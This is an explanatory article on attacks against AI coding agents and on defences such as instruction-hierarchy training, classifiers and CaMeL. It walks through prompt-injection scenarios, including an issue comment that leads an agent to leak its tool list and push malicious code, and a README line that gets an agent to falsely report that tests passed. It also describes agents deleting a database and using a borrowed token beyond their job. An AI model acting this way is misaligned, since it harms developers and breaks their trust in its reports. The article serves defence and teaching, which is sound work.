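# Prompt leaking, tool misuse and agent privilege escalation in AI coding tools

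## How AI coding tools work and where attacks enter

AI coding tools are programs that use a large language model to write, change and run software. Early ones finished a line of code or suggested a function. Current ones, which their makers usually call coding agents, take a request in ordinary English and carry it out over many steps. They open files, edit them, run commands in a terminal, read the error messages and try again. Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex all work like this. To be useful, they need access to a developer's machine and often to the developer's accounts, and while working they read a lot of text that strangers wrote.

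Four terms cover most of what can go wrong. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Prompt leaking is the disclosure of instructions and other material that the tool normally hides. Tool misuse is harmful use of a tool that the agent is allowed to use, whether or not an attacker caused it. Agent privilege escalation means that an agent, or text that steers it, gains or uses authority that nobody meant it to have. All four problems arise from how these tools combine text and act on the result.

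### One turn of a coding agent

A language model only produces text. The software around it, known as the harness, collects the text that goes in, runs the actions that the model requests and enforces permissions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex. One turn, from request to answer, goes roughly like this:

1. The developer types a request. In Bolin's example it is to add an architecture diagram to the project's README file.
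2. The harness assembles the context, meaning everything the model will receive. This includes the system prompt (the maker's standing instructions), definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders and network addresses the agent may use, any instructions the developer has saved, the current folder and, last, the request itself.
3. The model generates a reply. Either the reply is a message to the developer, which ends the turn, or it is a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run something. Here the call names the shell tool and a command that prints the README.
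4. The harness checks the call against its permission settings and runs it.
5. The harness adds the call and its output to the context and sends everything back to the model. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model produces a message instead of a tool call.

Each new prompt in this cycle begins with the entire previous prompt, partly so that OpenAI can reuse earlier computation. A sentence the agent read in a file at its second step is therefore still in the context at its hundredth, and it stays there for the developer's next request. Codex replaces the conversation with a condensed version only when the conversation exceeds a set length. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so few developers will have read everything in the context.

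The developer sees only part of the context. The system prompt, the tool descriptions and much of the retrieved text are hidden, and prompt leaking exposes this hidden context.

Step 4 deserves the most attention from defenders. A harmful tool call is only text until the harness runs it, so ordinary code can still block it before then.

### Message types and project files

The harness labels each item in the context with a role. Codex uses four roles, which Bolin lists from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier replies). Tool output is a separate type of item. Other vendors use different formats. Anthropic's, for example, puts tool results in a marked block inside a user message. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares four such formats and reduces them to three instruction levels, with system text ranked highest,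 then user text, then tool output.

A file's level depends on how it gets into the context. When the agent opens a README with its file-reading tool, the contents arrive as tool output, which ranks lowest. Many projects also contain an instruction file for agents, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that gives coding conventions or explains how to run the tests. The harness loads this file automatically. He and colleagues found that Claude Code presents CLAUDE.md at the user level, and Codex does the same with AGENTS.md, so the text counts as if the developer had typed it. Kimi and OpenCode put AGENTS.md at the system level, above the developer's own request.

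Loading an agent's instructions from a rule file in the project folder is convenient for a team that wrote the file itself, but risky for a developer who has just downloaded the repository. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight widely used coding agents and found that all eight kept rule files inside the project folder, where anyone who controls the project can write them. Seven of the eight inserted the contents into the prompt without telling the user.

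Subagents complicate the ranking further. A subagent is a second model session that handles part of the main agent's task. The harness sends it that part as a user message even though a model wrote it, so the record of the text's original source can be lost.

### Tools from outside

Every coding agent has built-in tools, most importantly a shell and a file editor. Developers add others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data sources. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits.

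An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one that searches an issue tracker or queries a database. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that the client inside the coding tool requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the server and passes the result back to the model. The list may change over time.

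Whoever runs the server writes text that enters the context both as tool descriptions and as tool results. In Codex, the descriptions sit near the top of the prompt, ahead of the developer's request. A server can also annotate a tool, for example as read-only, but the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call.

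A coding tool's own restrictions may not apply to MCP tools. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a process can reach, covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The role labels don't strictly control how the model treats each message. Before the model runs, the service joins all the messages into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, with special tokens marking the boundaries between different kinds of message. Developers train models to give system and user text more weight than tool output. This helps, but it is a learned tendency that nothing in the system's design enforces.

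Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form, and a careless program pastes them into its own query. The fix is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such fix, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter uses a tool built on a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model has no built-in way to treat that line only as content.

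Willison (2022) named prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and hoped for something like a parameterised prompt, with instructions in one slot and data in another. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. David C expects that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, which is the safer assumption for anyone securing a coding tool.

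### Direct and indirect injection

Injection is direct when the attacker types the input, and the early work dealt with this case. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) showed that simple handwritten inputs could misdirect GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model. It distinguished goal hijacking, in which the attacker replaces the application's task with another, from prompt leaking, in which the attacker gets the application to print its original instructions. Willison had shown an example of a leak two months earlier, but the pair of terms comes from Perez and Ribeiro.

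A direct attack on a coding tool that runs on the attacker's own laptop does limited damage beyond leaking the prompt. The risk is greater when the attacker and the user are different people. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that somebody else's model is likely to read. The paper demonstrates the attack against code-completion engines and Bing's chat assistant, among other systems. An attacker can leave the text on a public web page, send it by email, or get a user to copy and paste it. A short first instruction can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. In the code-completion attack, the instructions entered through code imported from public repositories. The paper compares processing untrusted text in this way to executing arbitrary code, which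 is close to literally true for an agent that can run shell commands.

Sources differ slightly on what counts as direct injection. Lee and colleagues include rule files and MCP tool descriptions, since the harness puts them straight into the prompt. David C's definition depends on whether the attacker has direct access to the system, which makes both indirect. Under either definition, defenders have to plan for an attacker who is someone outside the session.

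### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler kept in a system directory recorded usage statistics in a file there. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

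Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the request because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

No single piece of the code was wrong. Hardy explains that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and could not specify which one a given request relied on. Checking file names was impractical because the list of sensitive files kept growing and some users had good reason to write to them. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The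 user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the debugging output.

A coding agent is in a similar position because it acts with the developer's authority but takes direction from text written by many people. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because a designer can repair a compiler but cannot reliably stop a model from acting on the wrong text. He advises asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and treating that as the damage an injection could cause.

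### An example workstation

As an example, a developer finds an unfamiliar repository and asks a coding agent to get it running. The developer's workstation holds a cloud key in a settings file, an SSH key for logging in to servers, and a GitHub token with write access to 12 repositories. The agent can use a shell, edit files, fetch web pages and read an issue tracker. The shell runs under the developer's account and is not yet sandboxed.

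An outsider can write to more of this than the developer might expect:

| What an outsider can write | How it enters the context | Usual instruction level |
|---|---|---|
| README, source code and comments | The agent reads or searches the files | Tool |
| Names of files and folders | The agent lists a directory | Tool |
| The project's instruction file | The harness loads it automatically | User or system |
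| Third-party modules | The agent reads their files or sees their output | Tool |
| Web pages, including documentation | The agent fetches them | Tool |
| Issues and comments | The agent reads the tracker | Tool |

If the agent reaches the issue tracker through an MCP server, the server's tool descriptions can also carry an attack. In Lee and colleagues' tests, all eight agents accepted text injected through such descriptions.

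On the other side is what the agent can reach:

- every file that the developer's account can read, including the settings file and the SSH key
- the cloud account and the servers that those keys open
- all 12 repositories, although the job calls for write access to none of them
- any internet address, through the shell or the web tool
- the project's own files, including the instruction file that the next session will load

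The repository's code is also a danger, since a malicious setup script does harm no matter who runs it. With an agent, plain text can have a similar effect. Suppose someone posts a comment in the issue tracker telling whoever sets up the project to send the settings file to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, its next tool call is a shell command that runs under the developer's account. The operating system treats the command as a user reading their own file and, like the one at Tymshare, allows it.

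Lee and colleagues cite a flaw of this kind in Cursor, in which a malicious prompt in a public issue led the agent to send out files such as SSH keys without asking for approval. They do not mention a fix. In their own tests, they ran arbitrary commands on five of the eight agents and extracted data from four, also without any action by the user. They withheld the product names because the vendors were still dealing with the reports.

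In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project described the same danger in terms of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The example workstation has all three. The project describes any agent with unrestrained shell access as "one injected instruction away from exfiltration", whether the shell is built in or comes from a server. It also assesses risk across the whole session. A tool that reads issues is harmless enough alone, but can become part of an attack once the same session has a shell and a cloud key.

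## Telling the four categories apart

Each of the four categories describes a different kind of failure, and a single incident can involve several. An investigator will therefore learn more by checking for each kind than by trying to pick one label.

Each category's definition gives one question to ask:

1. Did the model follow an attacker's instructions? If so, there was a prompt injection.
2. Did hidden context, such as the system prompt or tool descriptions, reach someone who should not have it? If so, there was a prompt leak.
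3. Did the agent do harm with a permitted tool? If so, there was tool misuse.
4. Did the agent, or text steering it, gain or use authority that nobody intended for this job? If so, there was a privilege escalation. This includes text that gains a higher instruction level than its source justifies.

A yes to one question doesn't settle the others, so each incident needs all four answers.

The question about authority needs a baseline. What the developer meant the agent to be able to do for the job is a better one than the system's own permissions, which may allow far more than anyone intended. On the example workstation, the GitHub token allows writing to 12 repositories, but the developer only asked the agent to get an unfamiliar project running.

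### Four versions of the same job

Suppose the developer makes that request on four occasions, and something different goes wrong each time.

*The published log.* The harness writes everything it sends to the model to a debugging log in the project folder. The developer later publishes the folder without noticing the log. Strangers can now read the system prompt and the tool descriptions, although nobody steered the model and the agent did nothing harmful.

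An agent is setting up a project, but setup fails because an older local database already has the name the project needs. The agent deletes the old database, which holds the only copy of some test data, and creates a new one. The agent has permission to delete the database, and no outsider is involved.

The project uses a library from one of the developer's 12 repositories, and a bug in the library breaks the setup. The agent finds the GitHub token, fixes the bug and pushes the change. The fix is correct and does no damage, but the developer never meant this job to include writing to that repository.

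A stranger posts a comment in the issue tracker asking any agent that sets up the project to send its instructions and tool list to an outside address. The agent reads the comment and complies. The stranger learns from the list that the agent has a shell and can reach GitHub, then posts a second comment. The next day, the agent reads it and uses its shell and the developer's token to add malicious code to one of the 12 repositories.

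| Case | Injection | Leak | Tool misuse | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published log | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deleted database | No | No | Yes | No |
| Borrowed token | No | No | No | Yes |
| Public comments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Injection can also occur alone. A line in the README might tell agents to report that all tests passed, and the model might repeat this in its summary without running any. The developer gets a false report, but the attacker's text never led to a tool call.

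For the public comments, each yes corresponds to a different place where a defender could have limited the damage. Even though the model had followed both comments, a block on unfamiliar addresses would have prevented the leak and a read-only token would have prevented the push.

### What OWASP, MITRE and NIST call them

Security teams will find these problems under other names in two ranked lists of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers a language model as a component inside an application. OWASP (2025) released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 with input from over 100 contributors. It covers a model that acts through tools and carries memory between sessions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the newest LLM list, reports that OWASP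 regards the two as complementary, and a team securing a coding agent needs both.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The closest matches in all three are these:

| Category | OWASP LLM list, 2026 | OWASP agentic list, 2025 | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Prompt Injection (1st) | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | LLM Prompt Injection |
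| Prompt leaking | Hidden Context Exposure (8th) | No entry of its own | Extract LLM System Prompt; Tool Definitions |
| Tool misuse | Excessive Agency (3rd) | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Agent privilege escalation | Excessive Agency (3rd) | Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) | AI Agent Tool Invocation; Escape to Host |

Excessive Agency appears twice because it is a design weakness that can result in either tool misuse or privilege escalation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives OWASP's three main causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. On the workstation, a tool the job doesn't need would be excessive functionality. The GitHub token has excessive permissions. Letting the agent delete a database without asking is excessive autonomy. All three can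 exist for months before anything goes wrong, so a reviewer can look for them in advance.

OWASP has also widened its entry on leaks. The 2025 entry, System Prompt Leakage, concerned system prompts that contained sensitive information. The 2026 version, Hidden Context Exposure, adds developer instructions, tool schemas and policy information, according to SC Media. This is close to the original idea of prompt leaking, but it covers far more material than the short application prompts that Perez and Ribeiro studied in 2022. According to Invicti, the new entry presents exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks easier, and grades its severity from informational to critical.

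*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of OWASP's agentic list, describes Tool Misuse and Exploitation as the harmful use of valid tools, often within policy and with the right permissions. It describes Identity and Privilege Abuse as occurring when an agent "inherits more authority than it should have". These descriptions fit the last two of the four questions well, but other entries on the list overlap with them. Unexpected Code Execution covers unsafe shell commands, and Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities covers poisoned tools. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which matches known incidents to entries, lists the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent under Rogue Agents, so someone who searched OWASP's examples only for tool misuse would miss it.

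MITRE ATLAS describes techniques from the attacker's point of view. Its entry *AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes an adversary who gains "increased privileges on the system" by running an agent's tools. PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces ATLAS entries, lists the technique under both Execution and Privilege Escalation. On this view, a stranger whose comment makes an agent run any shell command has already escalated, because the stranger could not otherwise run commands on that machine. This is true and helps in tracing an attack. But it makes nearly every injection that reaches a tool a privilege escalation, even when the agent used no more authority than its job required. A defender deciding whether to restrict the tool or the credentials needs a narrower definition that excludes those cases.

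ATLAS makes finer distinctions in other places. MITRE's *Tool Definitions* treats discovering an agent's tools as a separate technique, because the tool list reveals what an attacker could do through the agent and which agents are worth attacking. The stranger in the public comments case used the leaked list this way. Zenity, a security firm that worked with MITRE on the agent entries, describes another technique, in which an attacker sends data out in the arguments of an ordinary-looking tool call. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a February 2026 update added Escape to Host, in which an attacker breaks out of an isolated environment into the machine underneath. The deleted database doesn't fit naturally into ATLAS, because ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do.

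The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning groups attacks on generative AI by the attacker's aim: disrupting availability, violating integrity, compromising privacy or enabling misuse. Indirect prompt injection can serve several of these aims, while stealing a system prompt is mainly a privacy matter. Grouping by aim doesn't separate harmful use of a permitted tool from use of excess authority, since an attacker could do either for any of the four reasons. NIST's terms are therefore more useful for describing what an attacker wanted than for deciding what to fix.

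### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

Earlier editions of the LLM list relied on expert judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project built classifiers to sort the records. About 86% of them (6,639) had enough detail to be sorted.

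The expert vote supplied 75% of each risk's weight and the incident data 25%. The project leaders reasoned that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The incident data's 25% was enough to move a risk by a tier when the data differed greatly from the vote.

The voters' rankings and the incident record differed most on misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that seems credible. Voters put it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, and it finished seventh, up from ninth in 2025. This matters for coding tools because an agent can act on its own mistakes. Invicti gives the example of a developer assistant that reports a nonexistent critical vulnerability, which an engineer then spends three hours investigating. By the four questions, this is a minor case of tool misuse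 with no attacker.

Prompt injection showed the opposite pattern. Practitioners voted it first, but the incident data alone would have left it out of the top ten. The OWASP report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because a rare problem and a well-defended one both leave few records. Sorting may also have lowered the count, because a classifier might reasonably file an attack under disclosure if it starts with an injection and ends with stolen data. The low count is equally weak evidence for injection being rare and for current defences working.

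Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgement and the record agree most clearly. Zenity supports the project and works on agent security, so it has an interest in that reading, but others say the risk rose because many more applications can now change files, send email and call cloud services. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he disagreed with the ranking. He argued that an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could leave an organisation less secure. His argument supports giving a repair agent the access that repairs need, but it doesn't justify giving a job a token for 12 repositories when it needs none of them.

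The ranking covers every kind of application built on a language model, from customer-service chatbots to coding agents. It is a reasonable guide to what a security review should include, but a team can't use it to estimate how likely each failure is on its own developers' machines, where nearly every agent has shell access.

### Whether the other three are just consequences of injection

A sceptic could argue that injection is the only real security problem, and that leaks, tool misuse and escalation are simply what attackers do with it. Much of the literature on OWASP's lists partly supports this. Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues, in *OWASP ASI02*, a guide from the AI evaluation company Galileo, say that injection is often the trigger and tool misuse the consequence. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* likewise says that identity and privilege abuse often follows injection. The ATLAS definition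 in PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes injection as a possible foothold for the later steps of an operation.

The sceptic is mostly right about attacks by outsiders. If the model had ignored both public comments, no leak, misuse or escalation would have happened.

Prompt leaking, tool misuse and privilege escalation can also happen without prompt injection. For example, MITRE's *Extract LLM System Prompt* notes that an attacker may obtain a prompt from a configuration file, which doesn't involve the model. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says that people can work out many of a system's rules by using it and watching how it responds. A filter that removed every malicious instruction would not prevent either kind of leak.

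Tool misuse has several causes besides injection. Bhavsar and colleagues list misalignment, unsafe delegation and ambiguous instructions. Their opening example is a Taco Bell ordering agent that put through an order for 18,000 glasses of water. Nobody had hacked the agent, and it used only authorised tools. In the same way, a coding agent that misreads "clean up the project" can do more lasting damage.

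Privilege escalation often begins with how agents share work. PointGuard AI describes a manager agent that gives a worker agent its full access for a narrow task, and agents that keep credentials which are then misused in later sessions. Sotiropoulos describes a developer's assistant whose powerful GitHub token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handoff. An attacker then sends that agent a request, and it makes a private repository public or deletes it. The attacker has to get the agent to accept the request, but the agent already has more authority than it should, so a legitimate user's badly worded request could cause the same loss.

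Even if every incident began with an injection, the categories would be worth separating because they need different fixes. Fixes for injection aim to reduce the influence of untrusted text on the model. For leaks, OWASP recommends keeping credentials out of the system prompt and enforcing access rules in ordinary code outside the model. Fixes for tool misuse limit what each tool can do, for example by capping calls or requiring confirmation before a deletion. Bhavsar and colleagues point out that tool misuse can leave no permission violation in the logs, so a team that monitors only for denied requests won't see it. Fixing escalation requires narrower credentials, and Sotiropoulos recommends tokens that work only for a particular workflow.

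These repairs can't replace one another. A narrower GitHub token would not have prevented the database deletion, and the agent could still have pushed code with the borrowed token if deletions had required confirmation. A team also can't rely on stopping injection alone, since David C expects that nobody may ever fully mitigate it.

### Where the boundaries remain unclear

The line between tool misuse and privilege escalation is the least settled, and OWASP contributors disagreed about it. *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md* (Gaurav M and Goodman), an early draft of the tool misuse entry, included a case in which one agent persuades another to carry out a privileged task. A reviewer thought this was an identity problem and belonged under ASI03. The reply was that such a case is an identity problem if the first agent used a fake token or a spoofed identity, and tool misuse if it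 only persuaded the second agent to do something the second agent was already authorized to do. Where spoofing made the misuse possible, identity is the primary cause.

The test is clear, but later descriptions of the list don't follow it. PointGuard AI includes under ASI03 the case where a low-privilege agent relays valid-looking instructions to a more powerful one, although nobody has faked an identity. The contributors also disagreed about chains of individually permitted calls, such as reading a database, exporting the result and emailing it to an outside address. The reviewer assigned these to ASI03, and the person who replied agreed to remove them from ASI02, yet Bhavsar and colleagues still list tool chaining as an ASI02 pattern.

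Hardy's compiler shows why the disagreement persists. It ran under its own identity and wrote to a file it had permission to write, so the incident would be tool misuse under the drafters' test. But Tymshare had granted that permission for usage statistics, and the compiler used it for a customer's debugging output. That was also an escalation, judged by what the staff intended. It is practical to record both, because Tymshare could have prevented the loss either by restricting the output option or by narrowing the compiler's permission.

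The boundary of injection is also unclear. A README normally contains setup commands, and a developer who asks an agent to get a project running wants it to follow them. If the project's owner has included a malicious command, an agent that runs it is following an attacker's instructions while also doing what the developer asked. A careful human might run the same command. This is an injection under the definition used here, but training a model to ignore instructions in files won't help much, because the job requires following some of them. Checking what the command does, or running it in isolation, is more promising.

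Prompt leaks are hard to classify because it can be unclear what counts as hidden context. If the agent opens the workstation's settings file, the cloud key becomes part of the model's context, and sending it to a stranger is both a prompt leak and a theft of credentials. If a shell command uploads the file without displaying it, the stranger gets the same key, but this is not a prompt leak because the model never receives the key. A filter on the model's context could detect the key only in the first case.

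It is sometimes impossible to tell afterwards whether an agent had the authority to do what it did, because nobody had decided what it should be able to do. A developer who saved a GitHub token two years ago may not have considered whether an agent could use it. A team can avoid this problem by writing down which files, accounts and actions the job requires before the agent starts.

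## Reducing prompt injection

Even with a written list of what a job requires, the model can still read a malicious comment and act on it. Defenders can make this less likely by training the model to give less weight to text from low-ranked sources, screening text or actions with a separate classifier, or designing the system so that untrusted text never determines which action the agent takes. Training and screening lower the odds of a successful attack and interfere fairly little with everyday use. The design approach can give a guarantee, but it makes a coding agent less useful.

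### Training models to rank instructions

Role labels only help if the model has learned how to use them. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described one way to teach this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They generated examples in which lower-ranked instructions either fit or conflict with higher-ranked ones, then trained the model to follow both when they fit and to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent when they conflict. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this raised resistance to system prompt extraction by 63% and also helped against kinds of attack that were not in the training examples. However, the trained model refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

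Wallace and colleagues used a blunter rule for web pages and tool results, treating every instruction in them as one to ignore. That rule suits an assistant that summarises web pages, but a coding agent has to follow a README's setup commands. Training for coding agents therefore has to teach them to judge whether a step serves the developer's request, and an attacker can make a malicious step look as if it does.

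StruQ (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the parameterised prompt that Willison hoped for. The application sends its instruction and its data as separate parts, with reserved tokens marking the boundary. Ordinary code deletes those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't forge a boundary. The developers train the model on examples with instructions planted in the data, where the correct answer doesn't follow them. Code makes the boundary reliable, but whether the model ignores instructions in the data still depends on its training.

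SecAlign (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) changes the training step by showing the model two answers to each poisoned input, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the planted instruction, and training it to prefer the first. This brought attack success rates below 10%, even for attacks much stronger than those in the training data, with little change in general usefulness. But StruQ and SecAlign both assume that the data contains no instruction worth following, which is a problem for files such as a README that can contain instructions the coding tool should follow.

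The largest developers now train their models against an automated attacker. OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using GPT-Red to make the model more resistant to malicious instructions while keeping its ability to finish legitimate tasks. A team that uses a coding tool gets this protection by choosing a recent model and doesn't have to configure anything. But the team can weaken the protection by letting outsiders' text enter at a high instruction level, as happens with a downloaded project's instruction file.

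### Screening with classifiers

A classifier estimates whether a piece of text contains an attack. It is usually much smaller than the model it protects. For example, the security company Protect AI released one in 2024 that it made by retraining DeBERTa, a compact language model. A tool's maker can add or update a classifier without retraining the main model, which makes it the easiest of these defences to deploy.

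The harness can apply a classifier to incoming text, outgoing tool calls, or both. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces approval prompts with a safety classifier, became the default in mid-August 2026. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny of Anthropic listed three layers of defense: the model's training, probes on its input, and a classifier that judges intent.

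Checking the tool call has an advantage because an attacker can word an instruction in endless ways but needs one of a smaller number of harmful actions. It is still hard to do well. A command to run the project's tests looks routine, but its effects depend on files the agent may have downloaded or changed several steps earlier.

The main drawback of screening is false alarms, which can far outnumber real detections when attacks are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the files and pages an agent reads contains an attack, and that a classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text. For every 10,000 items, it would raise about 100 false alarms and catch about one attack. A developer who has dismissed 100 warnings is likely to dismiss the next. Code is also hard to screen because harmless repositories are full of commands, instructions to the reader and, in security projects,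 sample attacks. Raising the threshold for flagging text reduces the interruptions but lets more attacks through.

Some teams scan a repository once, before the agent opens it. This catches malicious text already in the files. On the example workstation, the scan would cover the README, the source code and the project's instruction file. It would not cover a third-party module the setup command downloads, an error message the module prints, a comment a stranger later posts in the issue tracker or a web page the agent opens for documentation. Even the part of an attack that is in the repository may look harmless, because a planted instruction can make the agent fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

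In August 2026, wunderwuzzi demonstrated an attack that a repository scan could not catch. The user asked Claude Code to summarise a website, and text on the site led the agent to run the attacker's code. A scan would have had to examine that page when the agent read it. Screening therefore has to run throughout the session and cover every tool result. A scan at download time can at best supplement this.

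### How CaMeL separates plans from untrusted text

Training and screening are both meant to stop the model from being fooled. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers will sometimes fool it, and presents a system, CaMeL, that limits what they gain. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A planner writes a program from the user's request and never sees untrusted text, which is handled by a reader that has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

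Suppose that setup has failed on the example workstation, and the developer asks the agent to send the setup log to the project's support address, which is in the README. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planner receives the request and the list of tools. It writes a short program: open the README, get the support address from it, open the log, send the log to that address.
2. The interpreter opens the README and stores the contents in a variable. The planner doesn't see them.
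3. The reader receives the README and a request for one web address. The interpreter rejects any reply that isn't in the form of an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the README, which outsiders can write. It labels the log as private, because the log includes values from the settings file.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks its policy. Here the policy allows private data to go only to addresses that the developer typed, so the interpreter stops and asks the developer.

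If the README also contains an instruction for agents to upload the developer's SSH key, the reader may follow it, but it can only return an address. The program has no step that opens the key, and the README cannot add one.

A cleverer attacker would leave the program alone and replace the support address with their own. Splitting the work between two models doesn't prevent this, since the program would run exactly as the planner wrote it and send the log to the attacker. The provenance label stops it, and this is CaMeL's main advance over the two-model proposal.

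*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which proposes changes to make the system practical for companies, compares these checks with other defences. A sandbox controls only whether a program may send email, so one that permits outgoing email will also permit a plausible email containing stolen data. CaMeL checks each individual call and considers where the data came from. The check doesn't depend on recognising the wording of an attack, so attackers can't get past it by changing the wording.

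Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. That is a small loss in exchange for a guarantee, at least for office work. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

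"Provable" here means only that the interpreter enforces the policies whatever the two models produce. The guarantee fails if somebody writes a careless policy, and it doesn't cover whether the content is true. The README from the earlier example, which tells agents to report that all tests passed, could still lead to a false summary if the reader model writes it.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* considers a weak basis for strong claims about where information flows. Features such as dynamic typing and exceptions that redirect a program make its behaviour hard to analyse in advance. The paper proposes replacing it with a small language designed for security, with bounded loops and simple, explicit conditions.

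### Why coding tasks fit CaMeL poorly

The support-address request works because the planner can work out the steps from the request alone. But the steps for the developer's original request, to get an unfamiliar repository running, are in the README, and the planner has to write its program before anything has read that file.

The planner could write a program that gets the setup commands from the reader and then runs them. But text from an outsider would then determine what the shell runs, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. A strict policy would block every command, while a looser one would require the developer to approve each, and a developer who has approved 15 commands in a row will probably approve the sixteenth without reading it.

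A coding agent is useful largely because it can read an error message and choose its next step accordingly. CaMeL would keep that message from the planner, since it may come from a third-party module. The planner also couldn't work out how to repair a function written by a third party, because it couldn't see the code. CaMeL's 77% completion rate on AgentDojo is a poor guide to how often it would finish a programming job, because AgentDojo's office tasks seldom require an agent to change its plan as it works.

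*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a software engineering agent. In its safest design, the agent sees outside code only as a formal description of the functions it offers, with strict limits such as a maximum length for each function's name. A separate model without tools writes the description. This leaves an attacker very little room to insert instructions, but the agent also loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on when they use someone else's code.

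A more practical design applies CaMeL's approach to only part of the job. The agent can read, run and repair code freely inside a sandbox that holds no credentials. Provenance checks apply to the few actions that affect anything outside it, such as pushing to GitHub, sending data to a new address or using the cloud key. Getting the project running on the example workstation needs none of these actions, so the developer would be asked few questions. The guarantee covers only the outside actions, so an attacker could still ruin the work in the sandbox or slip bad code into the project, and someone would have to review the code before using it elsewhere.

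### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence with a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can study the defence and adjust each attempt based on what happened in the last one. Defences usually do much worse in tests that allow this, which are called adaptive tests.

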